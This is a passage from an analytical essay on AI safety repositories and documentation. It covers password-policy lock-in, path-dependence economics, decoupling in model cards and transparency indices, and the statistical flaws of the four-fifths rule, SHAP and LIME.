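The guideline gave even less support to frequent password changes. In one of its examples, a site makes people change their passwords every two years and locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses in a row. An attacker gets 4,380 guesses in those two years, while NIST's limit for such a password was about 65,000. At six guesses a day, the attacker would need nearly thirty years to reach that limit.

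The caveats were easy to lose as others passed the advice on. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) told readers in its headline that NIST had "some formulas". NIST's catalog of security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *IA-5(1): Password-Based Authentication*, required systems to enforce a minimum password complexity and a maximum password lifetime, but let each organization set the numbers. Some versions of the advice also became stricter. The 1985 standard allowed passwords of four characters and systems that used only digits. IdenTrust's *What is a FIPS112-compliant password?*, an undated help page from a company that issues digital certificates, says the same standard requires at least eight characters, with capitals, lowercase letters, digits and punctuation. The page also recommends changing the password every three months. The government withdrew the standard in February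 2005.

Better evidence arrived in 2010, partly because an attacker had broken into RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and posted more than 32 million passwords online. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues ran standard cracking techniques against samples from this list and several others, and concluded that NIST's score was not a valid measure of security. Attackers try the most common passwords first and get many of their successes early, whereas the score implied that the share of passwords cracked would rise in proportion to the number of guesses. Weir and colleagues acknowledged that none of the passwords came from corporate accounts, where people may choose more carefully. They also doubted that any other document had influenced password policies as much as NIST's.

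In the same year, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter used data from more than 7,700 accounts to test the assumption behind regular password changes. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, they found that knowing an old password makes its replacement much easier to guess, because people tend to alter the old one in predictable ways instead of inventing a new one. By 2016 there was enough research of this kind for Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot to review it in *Revisiting Password Rules* and question most of the standard advice.

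NIST changed its position in 2017, when its guidelines began saying that sites "should not" impose rules about kinds of characters and stopped requiring regular password changes, according to a comparison by Rolling Thunder Security. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) says that sites "shall not" impose character rules or require regular changes, so a site that does either cannot claim to follow the guidelines. Sites must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. They must also reject common passwords and require at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* says the benefit of the old character rules was "less significant than initially thought", because people get around them with passwords such as "Password1!".

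*Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, 2022) examined 120 of the most popular English-language websites. It found that 45% still required particular kinds of characters in passwords, five years after NIST had advised against it. Only 13% followed all the practices that the researchers considered well established.

This is roughly what one would expect if the old rules were locked in, but the survey could not show why each site kept them. Official and professional bodies still give conflicting advice, so some sites may have been following different guidance. Others may have left old code alone because their users bear most of the inconvenience. Passwords also fit Arthur's model only loosely, because a character rule does not protect one site better when other sites adopt it. Wider adoption does increase the supply of ready-made software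 and the number of auditors who expect the rule and ask questions when it is missing.

### How often are people stuck with the worse method?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis think that harmful lock-in is much rarer than Arthur's model suggests. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that early choices limit later ones, but point out that this is often harmless. Sometimes a choice turns out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. They see a real failure only if a better option was available, somebody knew or could have found out that it was better, and switching to it was worth the expense and effort.

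Even in the two-method example, an old method can be worse than its rival and still not be worth replacing if too few developers have yet to choose. Once 50 developers use A, the next 50 would get a total of 4,225 by joining them and only 3,875 by starting again with B, so they are right to stay with A. If 100 are still to come instead of 50, B is the better choice, with 15,250 against 10,950.

Liebowitz and Margolis also ask what the people in Arthur's model are assumed to know. They point out that if everyone can see how the values grow and expects many others to adopt, they can all choose B from the start. But they could also all choose A. When each user's benefit depends on the final number of users, someone who expects 49 others to pick A gets 59 by joining them and 4 by choosing B alone. Knowing that B is better therefore does not help much unless people also expect one another to choose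 it.

They answer that somebody can usually profit from solving this problem. In their example, the owners of two sites compete for 100 firms, and each site becomes more attractive as firms arrive. The owner of the better site could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract the firms, compared with only 1,450 for the owner of the worse site. The owner of a patented technology can subsidize its first users in the same way.

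Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the best-known examples, including the claim that the standard typewriter keyboard beat a much better rival. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the US for nearly two years. Despite that lead, VHS outsold it within months of arriving there in the summer of 1977. They found the two formats almost equal except that VHS recorded for longer, which buyers wanted, although people often cite VHS as an inferior winner.

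This is good evidence about video recorders, but safety methods differ from them in two relevant ways, the first of which is ownership. Arthur assumed that methods were open to everyone and had no owner who could set a price, which describes model cards and most published tests quite well. If nobody owns a better template, nobody can recover the cost of persuading the first developers to use it. Companies that sell testing tools do have an owner's incentive to persuade developers, so the objection applies better to them.

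The other difference is that a buyer could see how long a tape recorded. A developer that runs a jailbreak test sees which attacks succeeded, but may never learn which ones the test left out. Serious failures are rare and usually have several causes, and the people harmed are often not the people who chose the test. Competition can't favor the better method if users can't tell which one it is. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, found no empirical support for claims that private markets lock in inferior options, but noted that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Government frameworks and shared safety catalogs are mostly outside the market.

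Poor visibility also makes lock-in harder to prove. If nobody knows that B is better, then nobody has made an avoidable mistake by Liebowitz and Margolis's definition. But sometimes nobody knows because nobody has paid for the research. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which people improve a technology and learn how good it is each time they use it, so they may abandon a promising method after too few trials. They accept that a central planner who funded experiments could avoid some of these errors. In AI safety, the closest equivalent is probably a curator with a research budget.

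By this standard, the password rules began as an understandable mistake and became an avoidable one. In 2004 NIST lacked the data to see the mistake, although it could perhaps have paid for a study. By 2022, any site that still imposed the character rules was contradicting advice NIST had published five years earlier, and removing them would probably have taken little work.

There is no equally clear case in AI yet. Researchers have found flaws in some of the fairness and explanation methods that catalogs list, but a flawed method may still be the best one available. To show lock-in, researchers would need to find a better method that developers knew about and could afford but passed over because the older one was already established.

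## The case that curation changes documents more than conduct

Both previous arguments assume that developers do what a repository recommends. A list can raise the minimum only if laggards carry out its practices, and a weak method can become entrenched only if people use it. The third view holds that developers mostly change their documents instead. If so, both supporters and critics of repositories overestimate their effect on AI safety.

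### Why organizations adopt forms they do not use

The concept of decoupling comes from sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. An organization without them looks careless and may lose funding or customers. But the procedures often fit the daily work badly, so managers let staff do the job their own way and avoid inspecting closely enough to expose the gap. This can happen without dishonesty, because everyone may think the policy is good and assume that someone else is following it.

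In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become alike through pressure from powerful outsiders, imitation when nobody is sure what works, and professionals who take the same ideas from one employer to the next. The spread of frontier safety frameworks shows signs of all three. A practice can spread in these ways without reducing harm, so the similarity of companies' frameworks is weak evidence that the frameworks work.

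Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but left unclear what an employer had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she described how many created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed good faith while leaving managers most of their freedom. These structures then helped define what people understood by compliance. Edelman did not think they were always empty, since the staff of an equal-opportunity office can press for real changes. NIST's framework leaves its users similar freedom, because it calls for security evaluations but does not specify a test.

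The history of password rules suggests that written rules and actual practice are unlikely to diverge when software enforces the rules. Websites did impose the old character rules, because once a programmer had written them into the software, they applied to every new password. Most AI safety practices, by contrast, depend on a person doing extra work that nobody else checks.

### What developers write in model cards

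Model cards are the best-measured case, because Hugging Face hosts millions of models and anyone can read their cards. *What's documented in AI?* covered the 74,970 models on the site on October 1, 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a card, or 42.8% (the paper also gives 44.2%, which does not match its counts). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

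| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, which they already knew. Far fewer filled in the sections on evaluation and limitations, for which they might have had to run tests or look for failures. Training sections were also becoming more common, while those on limitations and evaluation were becoming rarer. Sections on environmental impact became slightly more common too, but model-building software had apparently generated 542 of the 639.

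Even the model cards with an evaluation section tended to give one overall result for a whole test set, not the separate results for each group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted. The use of model cards had spread much further than this kind of reporting.

Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, compared with 11.6% across all cards. This fits Edelman's account of documents that protect the organization, although a warning that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool may also protect patients.

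Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) counted slightly earlier, in July 2022, for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*. They found non-empty cards for 21,902 of 55,280 models (39.62%) and read a random sample of 378 cards instead of relying on keywords. Of these, 93.7% had a section on basic model details, but only 6.9% had one on metrics, and one card (0.3%) had one on ethical considerations. About half had a heading for intended use, but in 31% of the sample that heading had nothing under it.

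Cards have since become much more common. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports a count from July 2024. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) and *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) each report another.

| Date of count | Source | Models on Hugging Face | Share with a card |
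|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Oreamuno and colleagues | 55,280 | 39.6% |
| October 2022 | *What's documented in AI?* | 74,970 | 42.8% |
| July 2024 | Rao and colleagues | 765,973 | 60.2% |
| By August 2025 | Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | 67.0% |
| December 2025 | Bajcsy and Keyrouz | 2.31 million | 67.3% |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because the first excludes empty cards and some of the others include nearly empty ones. Even so, a clear majority of models now have a card, up from a minority in 2022.

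Information about risk has not kept pace. Rao and colleagues searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, and found them in 17.3% of the cards from 2022 and 13.9% of those from 2024. Of the 64,116 cards with such a section in 2024, 52,983 still had the template's own text asking the developer to supply the information. Another 1,465 had no substance for other reasons, such as only pointing to a different card. The remaining 9,668, or 2.1% of all cards from 2024, had real information about risk, but many of these had copied it from one another.

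Hugging Face's built-in template probably explains part of this pattern. It makes publishing a card easy, even an unedited one.

Many new models are also adaptations of older ones. A developer can fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) and publish the result under a new name. Laufer and colleagues found that an adapted model's card is on average about half as long as the original's, and that about 30% of adapted models have cards labeled as automatically generated. A short card can be reasonable if the original card is thorough. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so the original model's safety results may no longer apply.

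### How much the averages show

These averages make the problem look worse than it is for most users. Hugging Face hosts many experimental models that hardly anyone downloads, and nobody is much worse off if the documentation for a student's practice model has no section on risk.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The study used a tool that extracts information from each model's page into a standard list of fields. The tool found a license for 73.1% of the models, training datasets for 39.4%, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%.

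The tool probably misses a lot. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although Oreamuno and colleagues found such statements in a sample of a few hundred. The limitations figure is close to the 17.4% from 2022, but the two studies covered different models and used different methods, so comparing them can't show whether anything has changed.

A comparison within the study is more reliable, because the tool treated every model the same way. Of the models that listed both a research paper and a dataset, 49% had information about limitations, compared with 7% of those that listed neither. Researchers are used to discussing limitations in their papers, and this habit may explain a full card better than the template does.

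Model cards appear more complete in smaller samples of better-known models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) sampled cards from the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models in October 2026. It found evaluation results in 73% of one sample of 198 cards and 49% of another sample of 98.

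These results can still mislead. Training the same model twice with the same settings can produce versions of different quality, and a developer may publish only the best of several attempts. Three of the 198 cards gave results for more than one training run, and no card in either sample mentioned how often training failed. A reader therefore can't tell from the published version's results whether the method would work a second time.

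Decoupling would mean that a card describes safety work that did not happen or did not affect any decision. A blank card isn't evidence of this, because the developer may have tested the model carefully and written nothing down, or may never have claimed to test it. To find decoupling, researchers would have to compare the claims in cards with what developers did, which they can't do by reading cards alone.

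Licenses allow a limited comparison of this kind, because a license tells later developers what they may do with a model, and researchers can see the terms under which those developers publish their own versions. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 cases in which one model was derived from another. In 85% of them the license stayed the same. Where it changed, it usually became more permissive, which tended to be more convenient for developers. The license for Google's Gemma models requires developers to pass its terms on to anyone who receives an adapted version, but when the license on an adapted version changed, the new one most often lacked that requirement. Some developers may have picked the wrong label by mistake.

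### Do users reward better cards?

*What's documented in AI?* includes an experiment on whether a better card attracts more users, as Mitchell and colleagues had hoped. The researchers picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model, averaging almost 600 words. They then compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

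The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart in November 2022. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. The cards made no visible difference to the 26 models in the first batch, whose downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, a handful of unusual ones could also have produced the difference between the batches. The experiment is weak evidence that a good card attracts users.

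It also provides little evidence about conduct. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the models stayed the same. If a developer can gain downloads by writing a card, users are rewarding the description of a model, and the developer has no extra reason to run a difficult test.

Later studies suggest that users care more about some parts of a card than others. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The popular ones had longer cards with more code examples and more links to software and research papers. This doesn't show that longer cards make models popular, since developers may document a model more thoroughly when many people already use it.

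By contrast, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that a model's popularity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the depth of its governance documentation, which covers topics such as safety and responsible use. Together, the two studies suggest that users look for help with running a model and mostly ignore the card's information about its risks. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) also found only a weak link between how complete a card is and how well the model performs.

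Bajcsy and Keyrouz propose regularly updating a draft documentation standard, using the cards of the most downloaded and most liked models as a source of best practice, by which they mean what the community commonly does. That would keep the standard close to what developers are willing to write. But if those cards are strong on code examples and weak on risk, a curator who followed them closely would produce a template that calls for less information about risk.

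### What the leading companies disclose

Large AI companies have more staff and more to lose than the typical Hugging Face user, so one might expect better documentation from them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data sources or safety test results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports on all three rounds of scoring.

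| Round | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers collected public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, researchers' own search for six | 41 | 95 |

In the second round, the researchers kept the same indicators but let companies submit previously unpublished information. Companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the rise. The scored list evidently prompted them to publish more.

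Companies could disclose some of the new information without changing how they worked. Several, for example, clarified that they did not use human labor to create training data. Some companies did change their work slightly, by setting up internal processes to gather the information the index covered.

The researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the drop from 58 to 41 does not by itself show a collapse in openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also cautions that the criteria changed. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell between the two rounds, by an average of 15.5 points. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six or fewer.

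Part of the decline is real and not a result of the new set of indicators. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies mostly know how to disclose the information covered by the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In 2024, at least one company scored a point on 96 of the 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM, the research center that hosts the index. Almost every kind of disclosure therefore already had a working example, but most companies chose not to follow some of them. Frontier safety frameworks are different because even the best of them are weak on risk analysis.

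Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. DiMaggio and Powell would predict roughly the same. A ranking may therefore pull up the worst performers without giving the rest much reason to improve.

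The index measures what companies publish, so it can't show directly whether they behave more safely. A company could test its models thoroughly and disclose little, or publish everything about a poor set of tests. The index's evidence on evaluations comes closest to showing conduct. In 2023 all the companies were opaque about risks and how they reduced them. By 2025 most were publishing a wide range of test results for their main models. This probably reflects some real work, since someone has to run a test before its results can be reported.

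Outsiders still have trouble judging how good that work is. Many companies gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen.

System cards have also appeared late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Neither case shows that the company skipped safety tests, but a card published after release can't help the first users decide whether to rely on the model. And a company that decides which of its models need a card can avoid the requirement when it is inconvenient.

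### Inside organizations

NIST's framework would test the third view better than any published card, because organizations that follow it are supposed to assign responsibilities and manage risks as well as write documentation. But its use is much harder to measure. An organization can adopt it without telling anyone, and the adoption rates quoted online for large companies are often given without a survey or stated sample.

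A good survey would also need to ask companies that use the framework which tests they added, who can stop a release, and whether anyone has done so. A company could truthfully say it uses the framework after spending an afternoon matching its existing policies to NIST's categories, or after hiring a testing team and delaying a product because of what the team found.

The main reply to the third view is that writing a document can change the work. Suppose the developer of a face detector has to fill in a table of error rates by demographic group. Someone must run tests to get those numbers, and a bad result is harder to ignore once it is written next to the name of the person responsible. Even a company that adopts the form to impress customers might then find a problem and fix it.

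In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed methods of documenting AI and 21 papers with relevant empirical findings. Only eight of the proposals came with empirical evidence about their design or use. In most cases, a template's inventors tested it by filling it in themselves, which doesn't show how a busy developer with less interest in it would manage.

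One of the studies they reviewed gave 23 practitioners a scenario and a dataset, and gave some of them documentation for the data. Those with documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting, though many of the others recognized problems once the researcher pressed them. Both groups had difficulty working out what to do about the problems, and the documentation didn't help much with that.

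Other studies are more encouraging. In one, documenting a dataset led teams to discuss how to label gender and decide together. In another, practitioners identified conflicts between a system's goals while writing about it. A study of Wikipedia communities found that people made better-informed decisions about AI systems when they discussed their values and wrote the documentation as a group.

The less encouraging findings mostly concern ordinary working conditions. Developers often doubt that documentation will help them get promoted, and their employers seldom reward it unless a regulation or a client requires it. Some copy text from earlier projects, even when it describes a different system, or leave questions blank rather than look for the answer. Others worry that a written record of possible harms could cause legal trouble or bad publicity, so the developers who have found the most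 problems may have the most reason to leave them out of their cards.

Timing also seems to matter. People forget details that they don't record during development, and reconstructing them later is slow and prone to error, so Winecoff and Bogen recommend writing the documentation while the work is going on. A team that waits until the day of release to fill in the card can only describe what it has already done, because it is too late to change the data or add a test.

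Practitioners also need the authority to act on what they find. In one field study, staff who labeled data understood that identity is complicated, but the organization still chose to record race in mutually exclusive categories. The researchers concluded that business demands had largely determined how the organization documented its data.

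## Do the listed methods measure what they claim to measure?

A developer who runs a listed test before release and acts on the result makes the model safer only if the test measures the right thing. A hiring tool can pass a fairness test and still discriminate, and an explanation of a model's decision can point to the wrong cause. For a few widely listed methods, researchers know fairly precisely how these failures happen.

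### The World Privacy Forum's review

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, looked for such methods in official guidance. It surveyed more than 30 tools and related documents, mostly from governments and international bodies, and reviewed in detail the 18 that met its definition of an AI governance tool. It also covered research from 2017 to 2023 on measuring fairness and explaining AI decisions, and picked out three methods that researchers had criticized. These were the four-fifths rule, a ratio that US agencies have used to screen hiring practices, and SHAP and LIME, which score how much each input contributed to a model's output.

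Seven of the 18 tools, or 38.9%, mentioned, recommended or included at least one of the three.

| Tool | What it does with the criticized methods |
|---|---|
| Chile's standard bidding terms for AI projects | Suggests LIME as a possible explanation tool |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Covers Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, in a detailed workbook |
| India's approach document on responsible AI | Mentions SHAP and LIME |
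| Monetary Authority of Singapore's fairness guidance | Refers to the four-fifths rule and names software that uses it |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Runs SHAP as part of its testing software |
| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | Names AI Fairness 360, a software package, as an example of guidance |
| OECD catalog | Lists 15 entries that use or include the methods |

The tally treats all seven alike, but a company that runs AI Verify gets a SHAP result, while a reader of the Government Accountability Office's report learns only that a certain package exists. The Monetary Authority of Singapore had even warned in an earlier document that explanation techniques "may themselves introduce bias". In the interview *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), Kaye first said that 38% of the tools "included faulty AI fixes", and only later described the figure as covering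 tools that mentioned or suggested them.

Eighteen tools is also a small sample. If Kaye and Dixon had drawn them at random from a much larger group, seven out of 18 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 61%. They didn't, so the real uncertainty is even greater.

Kaye and Dixon report at least 12 problematic items in the OECD catalog in their main findings. Their appendix lists 15 because it adds three software kits for measuring fairness. Two of the 15 are named or abbreviated SHAP and another two LIME, so the catalog contained fewer distinct methods than entries. The list also includes Data Shapley, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's performance. It doesn't explain individual decisions, so much of the criticism of SHAP doesn't apply to it. They flagged AI Fairness 360 because one of its algorithms draws on research that uses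 the 80% threshold, but a developer can use the package without running that algorithm.

At least some of the entries were still listed after the review. In February 2026 the OECD still listed SHAP, with a rewritten description that called the method "theoretically sound" and mentioned no limits. It also still listed LIME, which it recommended for "critical fields like healthcare, finance, and legal decision-making" without a warning. The two entries showed identical figures for citations (18,717), GitHub stars (11,500) and forks (1,800). Two separate methods are very unlikely to match on all three, so at least one entry probably had the wrong numbers. OECD pages from 2026 also still listed Data Shapley and InterpretML, another of the 15.

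An old entry isn't necessarily a bad one, so it matters what is wrong with each method and for which uses.

### The four-fifths rule

Many US employers gave job applicants tests, and after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 it was unclear which of these were lawful. In 1978, four federal agencies issued joint guidance, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a test had an "adverse impact" on a protected group, the employer had to justify it, usually with a costly study showing that the test was relevant to the job. To decide quickly which employers to examine, the agencies said they would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate.

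The agencies called the four-fifths ratio a rule of thumb. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) reports that under the guidelines, smaller differences could sometimes count as adverse impact, and larger ones might not when few people had applied. The Supreme Court noted in 1988 that courts had used the ratio as no more than a rule of thumb. Courts have since relied mostly on statistical tests, which take the number of applicants into account.

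Two invented employers show why that number matters.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 50 of 100 | 5,000 of 10,000 |
| Selected from group B | 39 of 100 | 4,100 of 10,000 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| Gap between the rates | 11 points | 9 points |
| Typical gap from chance alone (one standard error) | 7.0 points | 0.70 points |
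| z (gap divided by standard error) | 1.6 | 12.8 |

Statisticians usually start to doubt that chance explains a gap when z exceeds about 2. The rule flags only the small employer, which would see a gap of 11 points or more about one time in eight even if it treated both groups alike. The large employer's gap is practically impossible by chance, and selecting both groups at the same rate would have let through 900 more people from group B.

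The ratio also depends on how selective an employer is. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails, with a ratio of 0.75. An employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes, with a ratio of 0.81, although the gap is 17 percentage points instead of half a point. At the second employer, Black applicants are 2.7 times as likely as white applicants to be turned down.

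Switching to a test of statistical significance would still leave a problem, because with enough applicants even a trivial gap becomes significant. If an employer selects 50.0% of 100,000 applicants from one group and 49.5% of 100,000 from another, the gap is significant at the 5% level (z is about 2.2). Courts therefore tend to consider the size of a gap as well as whether chance could explain it.

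None of these calculations shows whether the employer selected the right people. Suppose a hiring model picks the strongest men and a random set of women, at the same rate. It has a perfect ratio of 1, but it passes over the strongest women. A developer who has data on how past employees performed can check for this before releasing the model, and Raghavan and Kim recommend using such data.

### From rule of thumb to software

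Programmers turned the four-fifths ratio into code. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that people working on responsible AI came to treat the rule as equivalent to disparate impact, the legal concept of a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. Only one of the 18 tools in the World Privacy Forum's review named the rule directly. Others included it through software such as AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas, whose users may never learn where the threshold came from.

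The documentation for Holistic AI's software lists "Disparate Impact" and "Four-Fifths Rule" as separate metrics, but describes each as a "ratio of success rates" and gives both a fair range of 0.8 to 1.2. This range is not symmetrical for a ratio, so unless the software fixes the order of the two groups, a user can change the verdict by swapping them. At the large employer, 41% divided by 50% is 0.82, which is inside the range, but 50% divided by 41% is 1.22, which is outside. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used fairness package, is more careful. It warns that "common usage does not imply correct usage" and gives the four-fifths rule as an example of misuse.

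Developers also use the ratio differently from the agencies, which applied it to past hiring. Raghavan and Kim describe companies that test a new model, remove data that contributes to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This may remove real discrimination, but a company can also arrive at a model that passes without finding out why the gap existed, and the result may be most useful as a legal defense.

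A company that uses a model to score applicants can sometimes pass just by choosing a convenient cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 80 men and 70 women score above the cutoff. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.875. If the 20 highest scores all belong to men and a manager interviews from the top until the jobs are full, the company may still hire only men.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses a similar ratio. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits* notes that the law requires auditors to report ratios but sets no minimum ratio, and that practitioners commonly use four-fifths as the minimum. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above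 the median, so an auditor who followed them could miss a ranking in which men took all the top places.

Few employers publish audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, which gives companies much discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with bad results may have fixed their tools, stopped using them, or decided that the law did not apply, and the published audits don't show which of these happened.

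The guidelines behind the ratio may soon be rescinded. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to the Justice Department, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, which is not a statistical objection. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the agencies behind the guidelines, had sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. Even if the guidelines are rescinded, the 0.8 threshold will remain in the software until programmers remove it.

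### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP builds on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1951 method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are a model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output.

For example, a lender's model might give an average score of 50 and give one applicant 90. Suppose her score would be 70 based only on her income, and 60 based only on her debts. Adding income first raises the score by 20, and adding it after debts raises it by 30, so income's credit is the average, 25. Debts add 10 if they come first and 20 if they come second, so their credit is 15. The two credits add up to the 40-point difference between her score and the average.

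With more inputs, the calculation covers every combination of them. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so software often has to approximate. Leaving an input out is a harder problem, because most models need a value for every input to produce an output. SHAP fills in the missing values from other data and averages the resulting outputs, and there is more than one way to do this.

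Suppose a model multiplies input 1 by 10 and ignores input 2, an exact copy of input 1. Both inputs average 0, and for one person both equal 1, so the output is 10. Conditional SHAP fills in missing inputs with values that fit the known ones, while interventional SHAP fills them in without regard to the known ones.

| | Conditional version | Interventional version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output with neither input known | 0 | 0 |
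| With only input 1 known | 10 | 10 |
| With only input 2 known | 10 | 0 |
| With both known | 10 | 10 |
| **Credit to input 1** | **5** | **10** |
| **Credit to input 2** | **5** | **0** |

The conditional version gives each input half the credit, even though the model never uses input 2, because input 1 can be worked out from input 2. If the developer deletes input 2, input 1's credit doubles while every prediction stays the same. The interventional version gives all the credit to input 1, but the calculation includes people whose two inputs differ, and no such people exist.

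This is a serious problem in a fairness audit. Suppose a lender's model uses only postal codes, in a city so segregated that postal code exactly predicts race. The conditional version would give race half the credit, which might lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses race directly. If the auditor used the interventional version, race would get no credit, and the model might wrongly appear to have nothing to do with race. The Alan Turing Institute's *SHapley Additive exPlanations*, an entry in another catalog, gives a loan audit as an example of how to use SHAP. Anyone who follows that example needs to know which version they are running.

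Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant. Some trusted the tools partly because they were popular. The OECD's practice of adding popular software to its catalog could reinforce this kind of trust.

### How LIME can miss the only thing that matters

LIME explains one decision at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simpler model, typically a linear one, to the results and uses that model to show which inputs mattered.

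A straight line can describe a model's behavior poorly. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who earns between $30,000 and $60,000 and rejects everyone else. For an applicant who earns $45,000, altered copies show the same pattern of approvals above that income as below it. The best straight line through them is flat, so LIME would show income as having no effect, even though income alone determined the decision.

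LIME also picks its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Many of these copies don't look like real people, so a dishonest developer could build a model that recognizes them and gives fair results on them while discriminating against actual applicants. Kaye and Dixon cite research showing that people can manipulate LIME's results.

### What the defenders say

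People who defend these methods mostly accept the examples but blame careless use. They argue that a SHAP score correctly measures only how much credit an input gets under a stated rule, compared with a stated baseline. It was never supposed to show what would happen if an applicant earned more, or whether a decision was fair. The conditional and interventional versions give different scores because they measure different things, and a competent user can choose between them.

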